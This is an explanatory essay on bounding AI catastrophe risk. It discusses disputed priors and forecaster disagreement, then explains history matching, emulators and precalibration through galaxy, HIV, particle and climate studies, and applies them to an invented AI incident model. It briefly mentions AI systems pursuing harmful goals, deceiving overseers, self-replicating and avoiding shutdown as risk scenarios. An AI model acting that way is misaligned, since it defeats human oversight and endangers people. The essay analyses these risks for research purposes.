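# Bounding AI Catastrophe Risk by Ruling Out Implausible Parameter Values

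## Why AI catastrophe models lack agreed priors

A catastrophe risk model is a set of explicit assumptions from which an analyst can calculate how likely a disaster is and, in many cases, how much harm it would do. The approach comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a severe reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined these into an overall estimate. Several groups are now trying to do something similar for advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, divides the work into mapping the paths that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path.

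Every AI catastrophe model has a structure, which consists of the events it includes and how they connect. It also has parameters, which are numerical inputs such as the yearly rate of a kind of incident or the chance that a safeguard fails. Structure and parameters together determine the outputs. People care most about the probability of catastrophe, but a model usually also produces intermediate outputs, such as the expected number of smaller incidents per year.

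### A chain of three steps

Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three steps in order: developers build a system capable of causing one, the system comes to pursue harmful goals, and the safeguards around it fail. A model of this sequence has three parameters, each the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. With values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%.

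Suppose nobody will commit to a range narrower than 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of each of the three steps. The result could then be anywhere from 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The three ranges alone don't make any part of that span likelier than another. Doing so requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over a parameter's possible values that the analyst states before using the evidence at hand.

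Two analysts with the same information about AI can reach very different estimates by choosing different priors, even if both priors look harmless. One might treat all values between 0.1 and 0.9 as equally likely, independently for each step. The average result is then 12.5%, and there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 10%. The other might think in ratios, so that a value between 0.1 and 0.3 is as likely as one between 0.3 and 0.9. The average then drops to 4.8%, and the chance of a figure above 10% to about 12%.

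A full prior also has to describe how the parameters vary together. If the probabilities of the three steps in the first analyst's version always rise and fall together, the average climbs from 12.5% to 20.5%, even though each step's own distribution is unchanged. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. They also consider the independence assumed in most current models rarely justified, since a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others too.

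### Randomness and ignorance

The 1% in the example reflects randomness, which risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knew all three parameters exactly would still not know whether the catastrophe will happen. The range from 0.1% to 73% comes from not knowing the parameters, which is epistemic uncertainty.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if the hidden faces are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. You can answer 1/3 by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but that assumption acts as a prior. With a real die, you could also roll it a few hundred times and count the stars. Cyber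 intrusions are common enough for counting to help, but existential risks from AI have no such history, and Lohn concludes that ignorance will dominate there for some time. He proposes supplementing the single probability with two other measures, belief and plausibility.

An agreed prior can be missing for different reasons. Sometimes nobody holds one. A specialist who has never thought numerically about whether an advanced system would deceive its overseers may have no distribution to report, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. Sometimes experts hold incompatible priors. Someone may also hold a prior confidently but have no reason for it that people with different background assumptions would have to accept. Careful interviewing might help the specialist who has never tried to put numbers on the question,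 but it helps much less when two specialists have tried and disagree, or when a government must justify the number to citizens who reject it.

### Forecasters who differ by a factor of 250

Lohn opens his brief with the best-documented case of incompatible views, which comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001, and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (generalists skilled at forecasting), spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million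 people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic initially forecast 0.10% and the median concerned participant 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, which still differ by a factor of about 167. The gap remained even though the median sceptic had put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

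The organisers recruited these people because they disagreed, so the factor of 250 is a poor measure of how far experts in general differ. The institute's larger 2022 tournament found a smaller gap. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports its median estimates for extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, roughly an eightfold difference. But the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Selection therefore explains some of the factor of 250, though experts disagree widely even without it.

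Both groups in the 2023 study thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human abilities, how often systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. In the three-step chain, they would give similar values to the first parameter and very different values to the other two, which are the steps with the least data so far.

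### What a record without catastrophe can settle

Disagreement over priors could shrink over time as evidence accumulates. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds between two theories after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Enough evidence with ratios far from 1 will outweigh whatever odds people began with.

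The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence does not bring people with different priors into agreement about AI catastrophe, because the likelihood ratios stay close to 1. Suppose one theory holds that AI will cause a catastrophe once systems cross a threshold they have not yet reached, and a rival theory holds that it never will. Both predict no catastrophe this year, so a year without one does not change the odds between them. Ten more such years below the threshold would not change the odds either.

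Years without a catastrophe are evidence against theories that place the danger in the present. If a theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year, the probability of ten years without one is only about 35%, so such a record shifts the odds against that theory by a factor of nearly three relative to one that predicts no catastrophe in that period. The same record provides very little evidence against theories that place the danger later, and most serious worries about AI are of that kind.

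More dramatic evidence would not necessarily bring people into agreement either. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown software vulnerabilities. One group might see this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control and raise its estimate of the risk, while another might expect the discovery to prompt regulation and lower its estimate. The gap between their estimates would then fluctuate instead of shrinking.

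A good reply is that the two theories concern far more than the date of the catastrophe. They rest on views about how learning algorithms behave, how firms compete and how governments react, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. People on a planet that had never been hit by a large meteor could still use ordinary physics to work out what an approaching one would do, and a patient enough reasoner should likewise be able to use everyday evidence to work out what AI would do.

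The other side replies that people agree on the physics of meteors but dispute the mechanism of an AI catastrophe, and that two rival theories can both be adjusted to fit the everyday facts. This seems right about some pairs of theories, but it assumes that the rivals already fit those facts equally well. The essay makes this a condition of its mathematics but doesn't show that it holds for the actual positions in the debate. An ideal reasoner might well do better than the essay allows.

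People's estimates of AI catastrophe risk have not converged so far. The essay suggests that rival camps agree in advance on an observable precursor and on the direction in which it should move everyone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for questions of roughly this kind. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI systems had dangerous capabilities such as replicating on their own and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

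### Whether governments may use such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is justified well enough for policymakers to use it without wider agreement, even if it is the best available. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by appeal to personal judgement. Extinction through AI has no suitable class of past events. It also has no theory comparable to the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust on the basis of a track record.

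Track records are nearly useless for judging estimates of extinction risk. Someone with an excellent record on elections could be wildly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell. For example, suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one reports it faithfully while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this exaggeration would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

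They conclude that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. A prior that its holder cannot defend to others is such a belief. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions.

Defenders of taking the risk seriously answer that if nobody can estimate it, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. A reader made this objection in a comment beneath the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, holds that the bar for taking such a danger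 seriously should be low. One sceptic in the 2023 study went further and saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high.

These replies give some reason not to ignore the risk, but they don't justify any particular estimate of it. Both sides end up calling for policies that would work across a range of estimates, so a defensible account of where that range begins and ends would help both.

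### What the modellers report

Most of the disputes above concern a single number that people estimate without an explicit model. Building a model makes the disagreement explicit but does not resolve it. Jackson and colleagues, who focus mainly on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, observe that analysts of catastrophic AI risk disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. Analysts have mostly responded by describing several scenarios side by side, and have seldom stated probabilities. When modellers do supply numbers, their conclusions can change significantly across a parameter's plausible range.

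The usual remedy is to test a model against outcomes, as insurers do with flood records, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent one. The workshop participants did not resolve this difficulty, but they suggested partial checks such as sensitivity analysis, which varies one input to see how far the result moves. If the probability of catastrophe barely responds to a parameter, an error in that parameter matters less. The participants also warned that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, since a model counts only the scenarios its builders thought to include. These are the considered views of 22 specialists, not measurements, but their doubts carry some weight because they have good reason to want the models to work.

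### Why agreement among language models does not help

In a recent survey, language models' estimates of catastrophic AI risk varied much less than those AI researchers had given. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question, put to the models in November 2026, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 0% and 70%.

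The agreement among the 241 models cannot be treated as 241 independent judgements, because the models learned from overlapping text that plausibly includes the survey question and its published results. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk considers independent judgement unlikely and suggests that the figure reflects an average of human writing, shaped further by the training developers use to align their models. Averaging the views of people who disagree produces a number in the middle but gives none of them a reason to adopt it. Jackson and colleagues also worry that when language models replace human experts, the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed.

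A prior is a distribution over a model's parameters, so even a trustworthy estimate of 10% for the model's output would not provide one. In the three-step chain, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 both give 10%. Safeguards fail 40% of the time in the first combination and half the time in the second, and the rates at which systems acquire harmful goals are also quite different. Someone deciding where to spend money on safety would need to know which combination is nearer the truth.

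Another response is to do without the prior. The analyst begins with a wide interval for each parameter, agrees with others in advance on which model outputs would be implausible, and discards every combination of values that produces them. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest probability of catastrophe among the remaining combinations.

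## How history matching rules out parameter values

This kind of elimination developed from a practice in the oil industry. Engineers cannot see inside a reservoir, so they simulate it, but the simulator requires values for many unknown rock properties. They adjust those values until the simulated wells reproduce the production and pressure recorded at the real wells over the years. They call this history matching, and they often stop once they have one or a few good matches.

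In papers from 1996 and 1997, Craig, Goldstein and colleagues put history matching in statistical form by measuring how implausible a set of parameter values is given the record. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower applied this measure to a simulation of the universe in *Galaxy Formation* (2010), with the aim of finding every combination of values that could give an acceptable match. An analyst with only one match can make only one prediction, and another match might have led to a very different one.

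To find all the matches, the analyst works in rounds, or waves, discarding combinations of parameter values that clearly fail and keeping the rest. The studies below all compare a model with real measurements. Few such measurements exist for models of AI catastrophe, so agreed judgement may have to take their place, but the steps stay the same.

### Starting ranges and first runs

The analyst first gives each parameter a starting range, without claiming that some values are more likely than others. In *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (2015), Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues did this for a model of HIV transmission in Uganda. They let the proportion of men in the more sexually active group range from 1% to 50%, and the length of long partnerships from 5 to 20 years. Wide starting ranges make sense because the analyst never tests values outside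 them in later steps.

Next, the analyst runs the model at a spread of points. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter soon becomes impossible, since with 17 parameters it would take 10¹⁷ runs. With 19 parameters, even testing only the corners of the space, where each parameter is at its minimum or maximum, would take more than half a million runs.

Most studies use a Latin hypercube design instead. For 30 runs, the analyst divides each parameter's range into 30 equal intervals and places the runs so that every interval of every parameter contains exactly one run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (Kimpton, Challenor and Salter, 2024) uses a 30-run design in a tutorial on a toy ecosystem. The two parameters are the reproduction rates of sheep and wolves, and the output is the time until the wolves die out. Thirty runs cover two parameters reasonably well, but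 they would leave a 17-parameter space almost empty.

### Emulators

To fill the gaps between runs, the analyst fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model that also estimates its own error. Usually, a simple formula, such as a quadratic in the parameters, captures the broad trend, and a correction moves the prediction towards the outputs of nearby runs. The correction assumes that similar parameter values give similar outputs. In the simplest case, the estimated error is zero at parameter values where the analyst has run the model and grows with distance from them.

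van der Velden, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Model dispersion with PRISM*, illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter. Its output traces a curve with two humps, a tall one at 2 and a lower one at −1.5. Five runs gave them a crude emulator, but it was good enough to exclude most of the range. They placed six more runs in the parts that remained and fitted a new emulator there. Only values near 1.5 and 2.5 then agreed with the observation, one on each side of the taller hump. The retained region can therefore consist of separate pieces, and a search for one best value could easily miss a piece.

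Emulators save a lot of time when a model is slow. One run of the HIV model took between 10 minutes and 3 hours, and its results vary by chance, so Andrianakis and colleagues ran each combination of parameter values 100 times. They estimate that checking their first large sample of combinations with the model itself would have taken about 1,000 years. With emulators, it took less than five minutes on a computer cluster.

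Emulators can be wrong, so analysts hold back some model runs to test them. In the first wave of the HIV study, the emulators for two of the 18 check outputs failed this test. The researchers set both outputs aside and added them later, when the remaining parameter space was smaller and the outputs were easier to predict. They could do this because a parameter combination that badly misses one output is ruled out, however well it matches the others.

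A model that runs quickly doesn't need an emulator. The three-step chain from the previous section is a single multiplication, so a computer can evaluate millions of combinations of parameter values directly.

### The implausibility measure

The analyst now compares each combination with what people have observed. For one check output, Kimpton and colleagues write the implausibility of a combination x as:

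I(x) = |z − E[f(x)]| / √(V_obs + V_disc + V_em)

In the numerator, z is the observed value, f(x) is the model's output at x, and E[f(x)] is the emulator's prediction of that output. The numerator is therefore the size of the miss. The denominator is the size of miss that one should expect from known sources of error. It contains three variances, a variance being the square of a standard deviation:

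- V_obs covers error in the observation.
- V_disc covers model discrepancy, the difference between the model at its best parameter values and the real system.
- V_em covers the emulator's error at x, and is zero if the analyst runs the model itself.

The formula adds the variances before taking the square root because the variances of uncorrelated errors add, while their standard deviations do not. The formula gives the miss in standard deviations.

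Suppose the observed value is 5 and the emulator predicts 9, a gap of 4. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the observation, 1 for the discrepancy and 0.5 for the emulator, so the variances add up to 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The implausibility is the gap divided by the square root of that total, 4 / √1.5, or about 3.27. This is above the usual cut-off of 3, so the analyst discards the point.

Now suppose the analyst trusts the model less and sets the standard deviation of the discrepancy at 1.5. The variances add up to 2.75 and the implausibility drops to 2.41, so the point stays, even though the prediction still misses the observation by 4. A low implausibility can mean that the model fits well, or only that the errors could be large enough to explain a poor fit. This is why the literature calls retained points "not ruled out yet" rather than good.

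Observation error is usually the easiest variance to estimate. In the HIV study, an acceptable match for the proportion of men with HIV in 1992 lay between 8.4% and 11.2%. The researchers treated this range as a 95% interval about four standard deviations wide, which gives a z of 9.8% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Because the model involves chance, they also added a fourth variance for the variation between repeated runs.

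Discrepancy is much harder to estimate, since it concerns what the model leaves out. Vernon and colleagues relied on the judgement of Richard Bower, the astronomer among them. He compared their model with a competing one and drew on his years of building such models, but he was still cautious about naming a figure and gave a range whose top was twice its bottom. The team discarded a combination only if it failed at every value in that range, which for a single output means testing it at the largest value. Andrianakis and colleagues set the discrepancy variance at a tenth of the variance in the model's own outputs, and described this as an illustrative choice. Setting the discrepancy too small can lead the analyst to discard the true parameter values.

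### Why the cut-off is usually 3

If x is the best combination, the miss comes only from the errors counted in the denominator. If those errors have mean zero, the implausibility is the number of standard deviations between their sum and zero. The cut-off should be high enough that the implausibility of the best combination would rarely exceed it.

If the sum followed a normal distribution, it would lie three or more standard deviations from its mean only 0.27% of the time. But people may be unwilling to assume a normal distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, this probability is at most 1/9, or about 11%, for any distribution with a finite variance. If the distribution is also continuous and has a single peak, the bound falls to 4/81, or about 4.9%, even if the distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim discussed this tighter bound in 1994.

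A cut-off of 3 therefore gives the best combination at least a 95% chance of passing on one output, provided the stated variances are right. This is not the probability that a retained combination is correct, or that the retained region contains the truth.

### Several outputs at once

Most models have several check outputs, each with its own implausibility. The simplest rule uses the largest, so a combination must pass on every output. A more lenient rule uses the second-largest and discards a combination only if at least two implausibilities exceed the cut-off. If the implausibilities are 3.4, 2.1 and 1.0, the first rule discards the combination and the second keeps it.

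Leniency is useful in early waves, when the emulators are still crude and a single bad one could eliminate good combinations. For their first wave, Vernon and colleagues ignored the largest implausibility value and required the second-largest to be below 2.7 and the third-largest below 2.3. Both cut-offs are lower than 3, but the team had checked them against 200 actual runs, and the runs they would have discarded fit the observations badly.

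The number of outputs also affects the cut-off. If each of seven outputs has up to a 4/81 chance of exceeding a cut-off of 3 at the best combination, the largest-value rule could discard that combination up to 35% of the time. With independent normal errors, the figure would be only about 2%. Vernon and colleagues raised the cut-off to 3.2 when they began using the largest value in their fourth wave. They also used a combined measure that allows for correlations between outputs, but this requires someone to specify the correlations.

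### Further waves and when to stop

After discarding implausible values, the analyst draws new points from the retained region, runs the model there, and fits new emulators to that region alone. These are usually more accurate because the runs lie closer together and the outputs tend to vary more smoothly over a smaller space. They may also capture the effects of parameters that the first wave missed. As V_em shrinks, the same gap between prediction and observation produces a higher implausibility, so the analyst can discard more of the region.

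In the worked case with the larger discrepancy, further waves could not remove the point if the emulator still predicted 9, because even a perfect emulator would raise the implausibility only from 2.41 to 2.53. Only a better observation or a smaller discrepancy could remove it. Analysts therefore often stop when the emulator's error has become small compared with the other errors. They may also stop because most new runs already match the observations, the computing budget has run out, or no parameter combinations are left.

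Deciding when to stop involves some discretion. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) set several conditions for stopping, one of which was that a wave removed less than 5% of the remaining volume. They stopped when their two models were close to meeting several of the conditions but had not strictly met any. A trial wave would have cut the estimated volumes by a further 23% and 13%, which they considered too little to justify the computation.

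Andrianakis and colleagues advise starting with the largest variances that seem credible. They point out that an analyst can reduce the variances at the end and see which other parameter combinations are ruled out, but cannot increase them. Earlier waves have already ruled out some combinations that larger variances would have kept.

### How it differs from Bayesian calibration

The main alternative to history matching is Bayesian calibration. It assumes that one unknown combination of parameter values is the true one, starts with a prior probability distribution over all combinations, and updates it with the observations to produce a posterior distribution.

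History matching needs only means, variances and perhaps some correlations, whereas a full Bayesian analysis needs a joint distribution over everything uncertain, including the parameters, the errors and how they depend on each other. *Constraints on galaxy formation models from the galaxy stellar mass function* (2016) gives this requirement as a reason for not using the standard Bayesian algorithm, since such a specification is "often hard to make and hard to justify". Vernon and colleagues add that a posterior may depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can state with confidence.

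History matching gives less information than a full Bayesian analysis because it does not rank the parameter combinations it keeps. An implausibility of 0.5 rather than 2.5 does not make a combination more probable, since the value may be lower only because the emulator is more uncertain at that point. Anyone who needs probabilities still has to add a prior. Vernon and colleagues accept that a full Bayesian analysis would support more detailed conclusions if it were feasible.

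Besides saving effort, history matching can show that a model fits nowhere, because it can rule out every combination of parameter values. A posterior always adds up to 1, so it will favour some combinations even if none fit, and a careful Bayesian would check the fit afterwards as a separate step. *Efficient uniform designs for multi-wave computer experiments* (2013) makes the related point that history matching doesn't assume a best combination exists. If no combinations remain, the analyst can increase the discrepancy and start again to see how large it must be before any fit. A very large discrepancy suggests that the model is inadequate.

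Andrianakis and colleagues combined the two methods by using their retained region as the starting point for an approximate posterior, with a flat prior inside it. They argue that most reasonable priors would be nearly flat over such a small region, which is plausible unless the prior is very sharply peaked.

History matching still depends on assumptions, because the analyst has to choose the starting ranges, the variances and the cut-off. In a later paper, *Galaxy Formation*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014) say that the problem makes sense only in a subjective Bayesian framework, meaning one built on someone's stated judgements. The analyst doesn't have to specify the whole shape of every distribution, which saves real work, but the discrepancy is still hard to specify, even for an expert with years of experience and good data.

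### A million simulated galaxies

Vernon and colleagues used Galform, a model that simulates about a million galaxies from the beginning of the universe to the present. It has 17 parameters for processes that astronomers understand poorly, such as how much gas exploding stars blow out of a galaxy. One evaluation covered 40 blocks of simulated space and took about 30 minutes per block, or 20 hours on a single processor. The check outputs were the numbers of galaxies at various brightness levels in blue and infrared light.

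Because of problems with the code, the team could not vary all 17 parameters at once until the fourth wave. In the first three waves they varied eight that they expected to affect the outputs or found physically interesting. They held the other nine at default values and added a variance to account for the effect of fixing them. None of the 993 runs in the first wave matched the observations acceptably, but the team could still use them to discard 85.1% of the parameter space. The share retained fell to 5.9% after the second wave, 1.6% after the third and 0.26% after the fourth.

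The cosmologists then made 2,000 new runs inside the final region, and 306 met the criteria. To their surprise, these 306 runs covered wide ranges of several parameters, because parameters could compensate for one another. For example, if exploding stars blew out more gas, the model could still fit as long as the parameter governing the gas's return also rose.

The team also matched sets of observations that some astronomers had thought incompatible under this type of theory. They credit this to a realistic allowance for the model's flaws. There is some reason to be sceptical of the match, because a generous allowance makes almost any match easier and the team's allowance came largely from one expert.

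### HIV in Uganda

The HIV model simulates individual people who form partnerships, infect one another and die. Andrianakis and colleagues varied 22 parameters and compared 18 outputs with data from a rural population in south-western Uganda, including population size, the share of people with HIV in each of three years, and how many people had more than one partner.

The first wave used 220 parameter combinations to fit emulators and 20 to test them, and its runs missed the observed HIV figures entirely. After nine waves, the retained region was about 10⁻¹¹ of the starting space. The researchers made 500 more runs inside it, and 65% of them matched all 18 outputs. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a very small region of matching values, but weaker evidence about HIV, because the allowance for discrepancy was only illustrative.

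In a follow-up, *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016) addressed the assumption that chance affects the model equally at all parameter values. They emulated the variation between repeated runs as well as their average. This required 43% fewer runs than an earlier version of the method and took 70% as long.

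### Particle collisions

Iskauskas and colleagues applied the method to Ahadic and Pythia, two rival models of how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors can record. Ahadic has 19 parameters and Pythia has 23. The researchers compared both models with 432 measurements from electron–positron collisions, emulating between 50 and 70 of them in each wave. They made about 1,000 initial runs per model and 800 in each wave after that. They allowed between 1% and 3% of each measured value for the models' flaws.

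Physicists usually look for a single best fit and then explore the values close to it. In the Ahadic model, the retained values of two parameters formed a banana shape, with points concentrated at each end. A best-fit search could have found one end and missed the other, which was just as viable.

The researchers also ran each model across its retained parameter values and compared the spread of predictions. The two models agreed on most quantities but differed noticeably on how energy is shared when a bottom quark turns into other particles. History matching either model alone would not have revealed that difference.

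### Why a tiny share can leave wide ranges

The retained shares are very small in large part because there are many parameters. If each of 20 parameters loses half its range, less than a millionth of the parameter space remains. The last column of the table below gives the share of its range that each parameter would keep if all the ranges shrank by the same proportion.

| Study | Parameters | Waves | Share of starting space retained | Share of each range, if equal |
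|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon and colleagues, galaxies | 17 | 4 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 70% |
| Andrianakis and colleagues, HIV | 22 | 9 | 10⁻¹¹ | 32% |
| Iskauskas and colleagues, Ahadic | 19 | 3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 67% |
| Iskauskas and colleagues, Pythia | 23 | 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 28% |

The figures for Ahadic and Pythia are rough because the researchers measured the box enclosing 800 sampled points, not the region itself. Real regions also don't shrink equally in every direction. In the HIV study, nine of the 22 parameters could still take essentially any value in their permitted ranges, even though the space as a whole shrank by a factor of a hundred billion. The researchers recommend running the model at many points in the retained region and reporting the range of predictions. Even a wide range may be enough if every value in it leads to the same decision.

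## Using agreed judgement where there are no observations

History matching needs observed values, and nobody can supply one for the probability of an AI catastrophe. But people who disagree about nearly everything else may still agree that some model outputs could not be right. For example, if a model implies that a thousand major AI accidents happened last year, something in it is wrong.

On paper, the method changes very little. Instead of an observation z and its variances, the parties supply a set of output values that they agree are implausible. An implausibility criterion is a rule, which the parties fix in advance, stating which values of a check output belong to that set. Write x for a combination of parameter values, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on for the check outputs, and J₁, J₂ and so on for the sets of implausible values. The retained region R contains every combination whose check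 outputs avoid all of those sets:

R = {x within the starting ranges : fⱼ(x) is not in Jⱼ, for every j}

The risk range runs from the minimum to the maximum of p(x) over R, where p(x) is the target output, here the probability of catastrophe.

A combination of parameter values now either passes or fails, and is not scored in standard deviations. The model's own flaws also have no variance term, so the parties have to allow for them by rejecting only what is too extreme for those flaws to explain. If no combination passes, there is no risk range, and either the criteria conflict or the model has the wrong structure.

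### An invented model of AI incidents

The following model and its numbers are invented. Suppose serious AI incidents start at a rate of L a year and a fraction s of them end in catastrophe. The starting ranges are 0.01 to 100 for L and 0.00001 to 1 for s. If incidents start independently and at a constant rate, catastrophes happen Ls times a year on average, and the chance of no catastrophe in t years is exp(−Lst). The target output is the ten-year risk, 1 − exp(−10Ls). With one incident a year, of which one in a thousand ends in catastrophe, the risk is about 1%. Over the full starting ranges, it runs from 0.0001% to almost 100%.

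The parties agree on two criteria:

- Criterion A concerns the expected number of incidents a year. The parties call any value above 10 implausible, because people would have noticed that many.
- Criterion B concerns the chance of three years without a catastrophe. Three such years have just passed, and the parties reject any combination that gave this outcome a chance below 5%.

In this model the expected number of incidents is L, so criterion A removes the top of L's starting range. For criterion B, exp(−3Ls) falls below 0.05 once Ls exceeds ln(20)/3, which is about 1. The table applies both criteria to four combinations.

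| L (incidents a year) | s (fraction catastrophic) | Chance of three quiet years | Ten-year risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.7% | 1.0% | Kept |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 98.5% | 4.9% | Discarded under A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22% | 99.3% | Kept |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.06% | Almost 100% | Discarded under B |

The surviving risk range is 0.0001% to 99.995%, hardly narrower than before. Criterion A removes many combinations but moves neither end of the range, since a lower L with a higher s gives the same risk. Criterion B sets the upper end, but three years without a catastrophe can only exclude catastrophe rates above about one a year. A bad enough catastrophe would also leave nobody to apply the criterion. The lower end comes from the lowest values in the starting ranges, which neither criterion rules out. Whether most of the surviving combinations have low risk depends on how the analyst spaces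 them.

So two reasonable judgements can rule out almost none of the parameter values. Researchers in other fields have had more success with similarly loose judgements, largely because they knew more about the outputs they were judging.

### Precalibrating a climate model

The closest precedent also concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. The circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would have major consequences for the climate of Europe and beyond. Challenor and colleagues had earlier used a simplified climate model to estimate the chance of collapse by 2100 at around 30 to 40%. Edwards, Cameron and Rougier (2011), in *Precalibrating an intermediate complexity climate model*, call this estimate surprisingly high and suggest that narrow priors may have contributed to it.

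Getting better priors from experts would have taken a lot of time. In one study of the circulation, researchers spent a full day interviewing each of 12 experts and covered only a handful of outputs, while a complex climate model can have hundreds of uncertain parameters. Edwards and colleagues therefore proposed a quicker step, precalibration, in which the analyst identifies outputs that hardly anyone would defend, such as a pre-industrial Arctic with no sea ice, and discards the parameter values that produce them. They call these outputs "unphysical", meaning that the outputs disagree strongly with what people know of the real climate, not that such a climate could never exist.

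They tried this on a later version of the same model, with 16 parameters and five check outputs. Each check output had a deliberately wide acceptable range. For instance, the strength of the circulation could be anywhere from 10 to 35 million cubic metres of water a second. The procedure went as follows:

1. They ran the model at 1,000 points spread over the starting ranges. Only 341 of these runs got through the start-up phase. The team examined 100 of the failures and found that 98 had apparently broken down because temperatures fell below −150°C. They decided to count a failed run as implausible.
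2. They used these results to predict where the model would run properly and made 1,087 further runs there, of which 799 got through start-up.
3. They simulated the years 1850 to 2100 with the runs that had started properly. Another 94 failed, which left 1,046.
4. They compared the five outputs with the acceptable ranges at 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000.

Of the 2,087 runs, 481 passed, so the team ruled out 77%. Roughly two-thirds of the rejected runs had failed to finish, and the rest fell outside the wide ranges. The team then fitted a statistical model to estimate the probability that an untried combination would be implausible.

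When the researchers varied two parameters for moisture transport and held the other 14 at standard values, they found a sharp edge beyond which the circulation collapsed. They then allowed the other 14 to vary, and ruled out a pair of moisture values only if no setting of the others made it plausible. Much of the region that had been implausible was no longer ruled out, because the other parameters could compensate. Part of it remained, so precalibration was enough to show that the edge is a robust feature of the model, although its position depends strongly on the other parameters.

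The same test applies to the incident model. The parties cannot discard s = 1 under either criterion, even though it may seem absurd that every incident would end in catastrophe, because s = 1 is consistent with both if L is low enough. To discard it, they would need a criterion about s itself and a reason that everyone accepts.

Edwards and colleagues list three advantages of precalibration: its criteria are relatively uncontroversial, it needs no prior over the parameters, and it makes no explicit or detailed use of observations. An analyst can therefore use the observations later in a full calibration without counting them twice. However, wide limits rule out fewer parameter values. Holden, Edwards and colleagues precalibrated a related model and found about 1,000 parameter sets that reproduced the main features of modern climate, but their predictions still varied widely. Tighter limits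 would rule out more, but more people would dispute them. Edwards and colleagues also warn that in risk assessment the "almost implausible" values may lead to the greatest losses, so an error at the edge of the retained region can matter a great deal.

The climate researchers could set uncontroversial limits because people already know roughly how warm the Atlantic is. Their criteria rest on many measurements, even though the calculation uses none of them directly. A panel on AI catastrophe would have much less evidence for its limits, and its members might agree only because they share the same guesses.

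### Ruling out priors by their predictions

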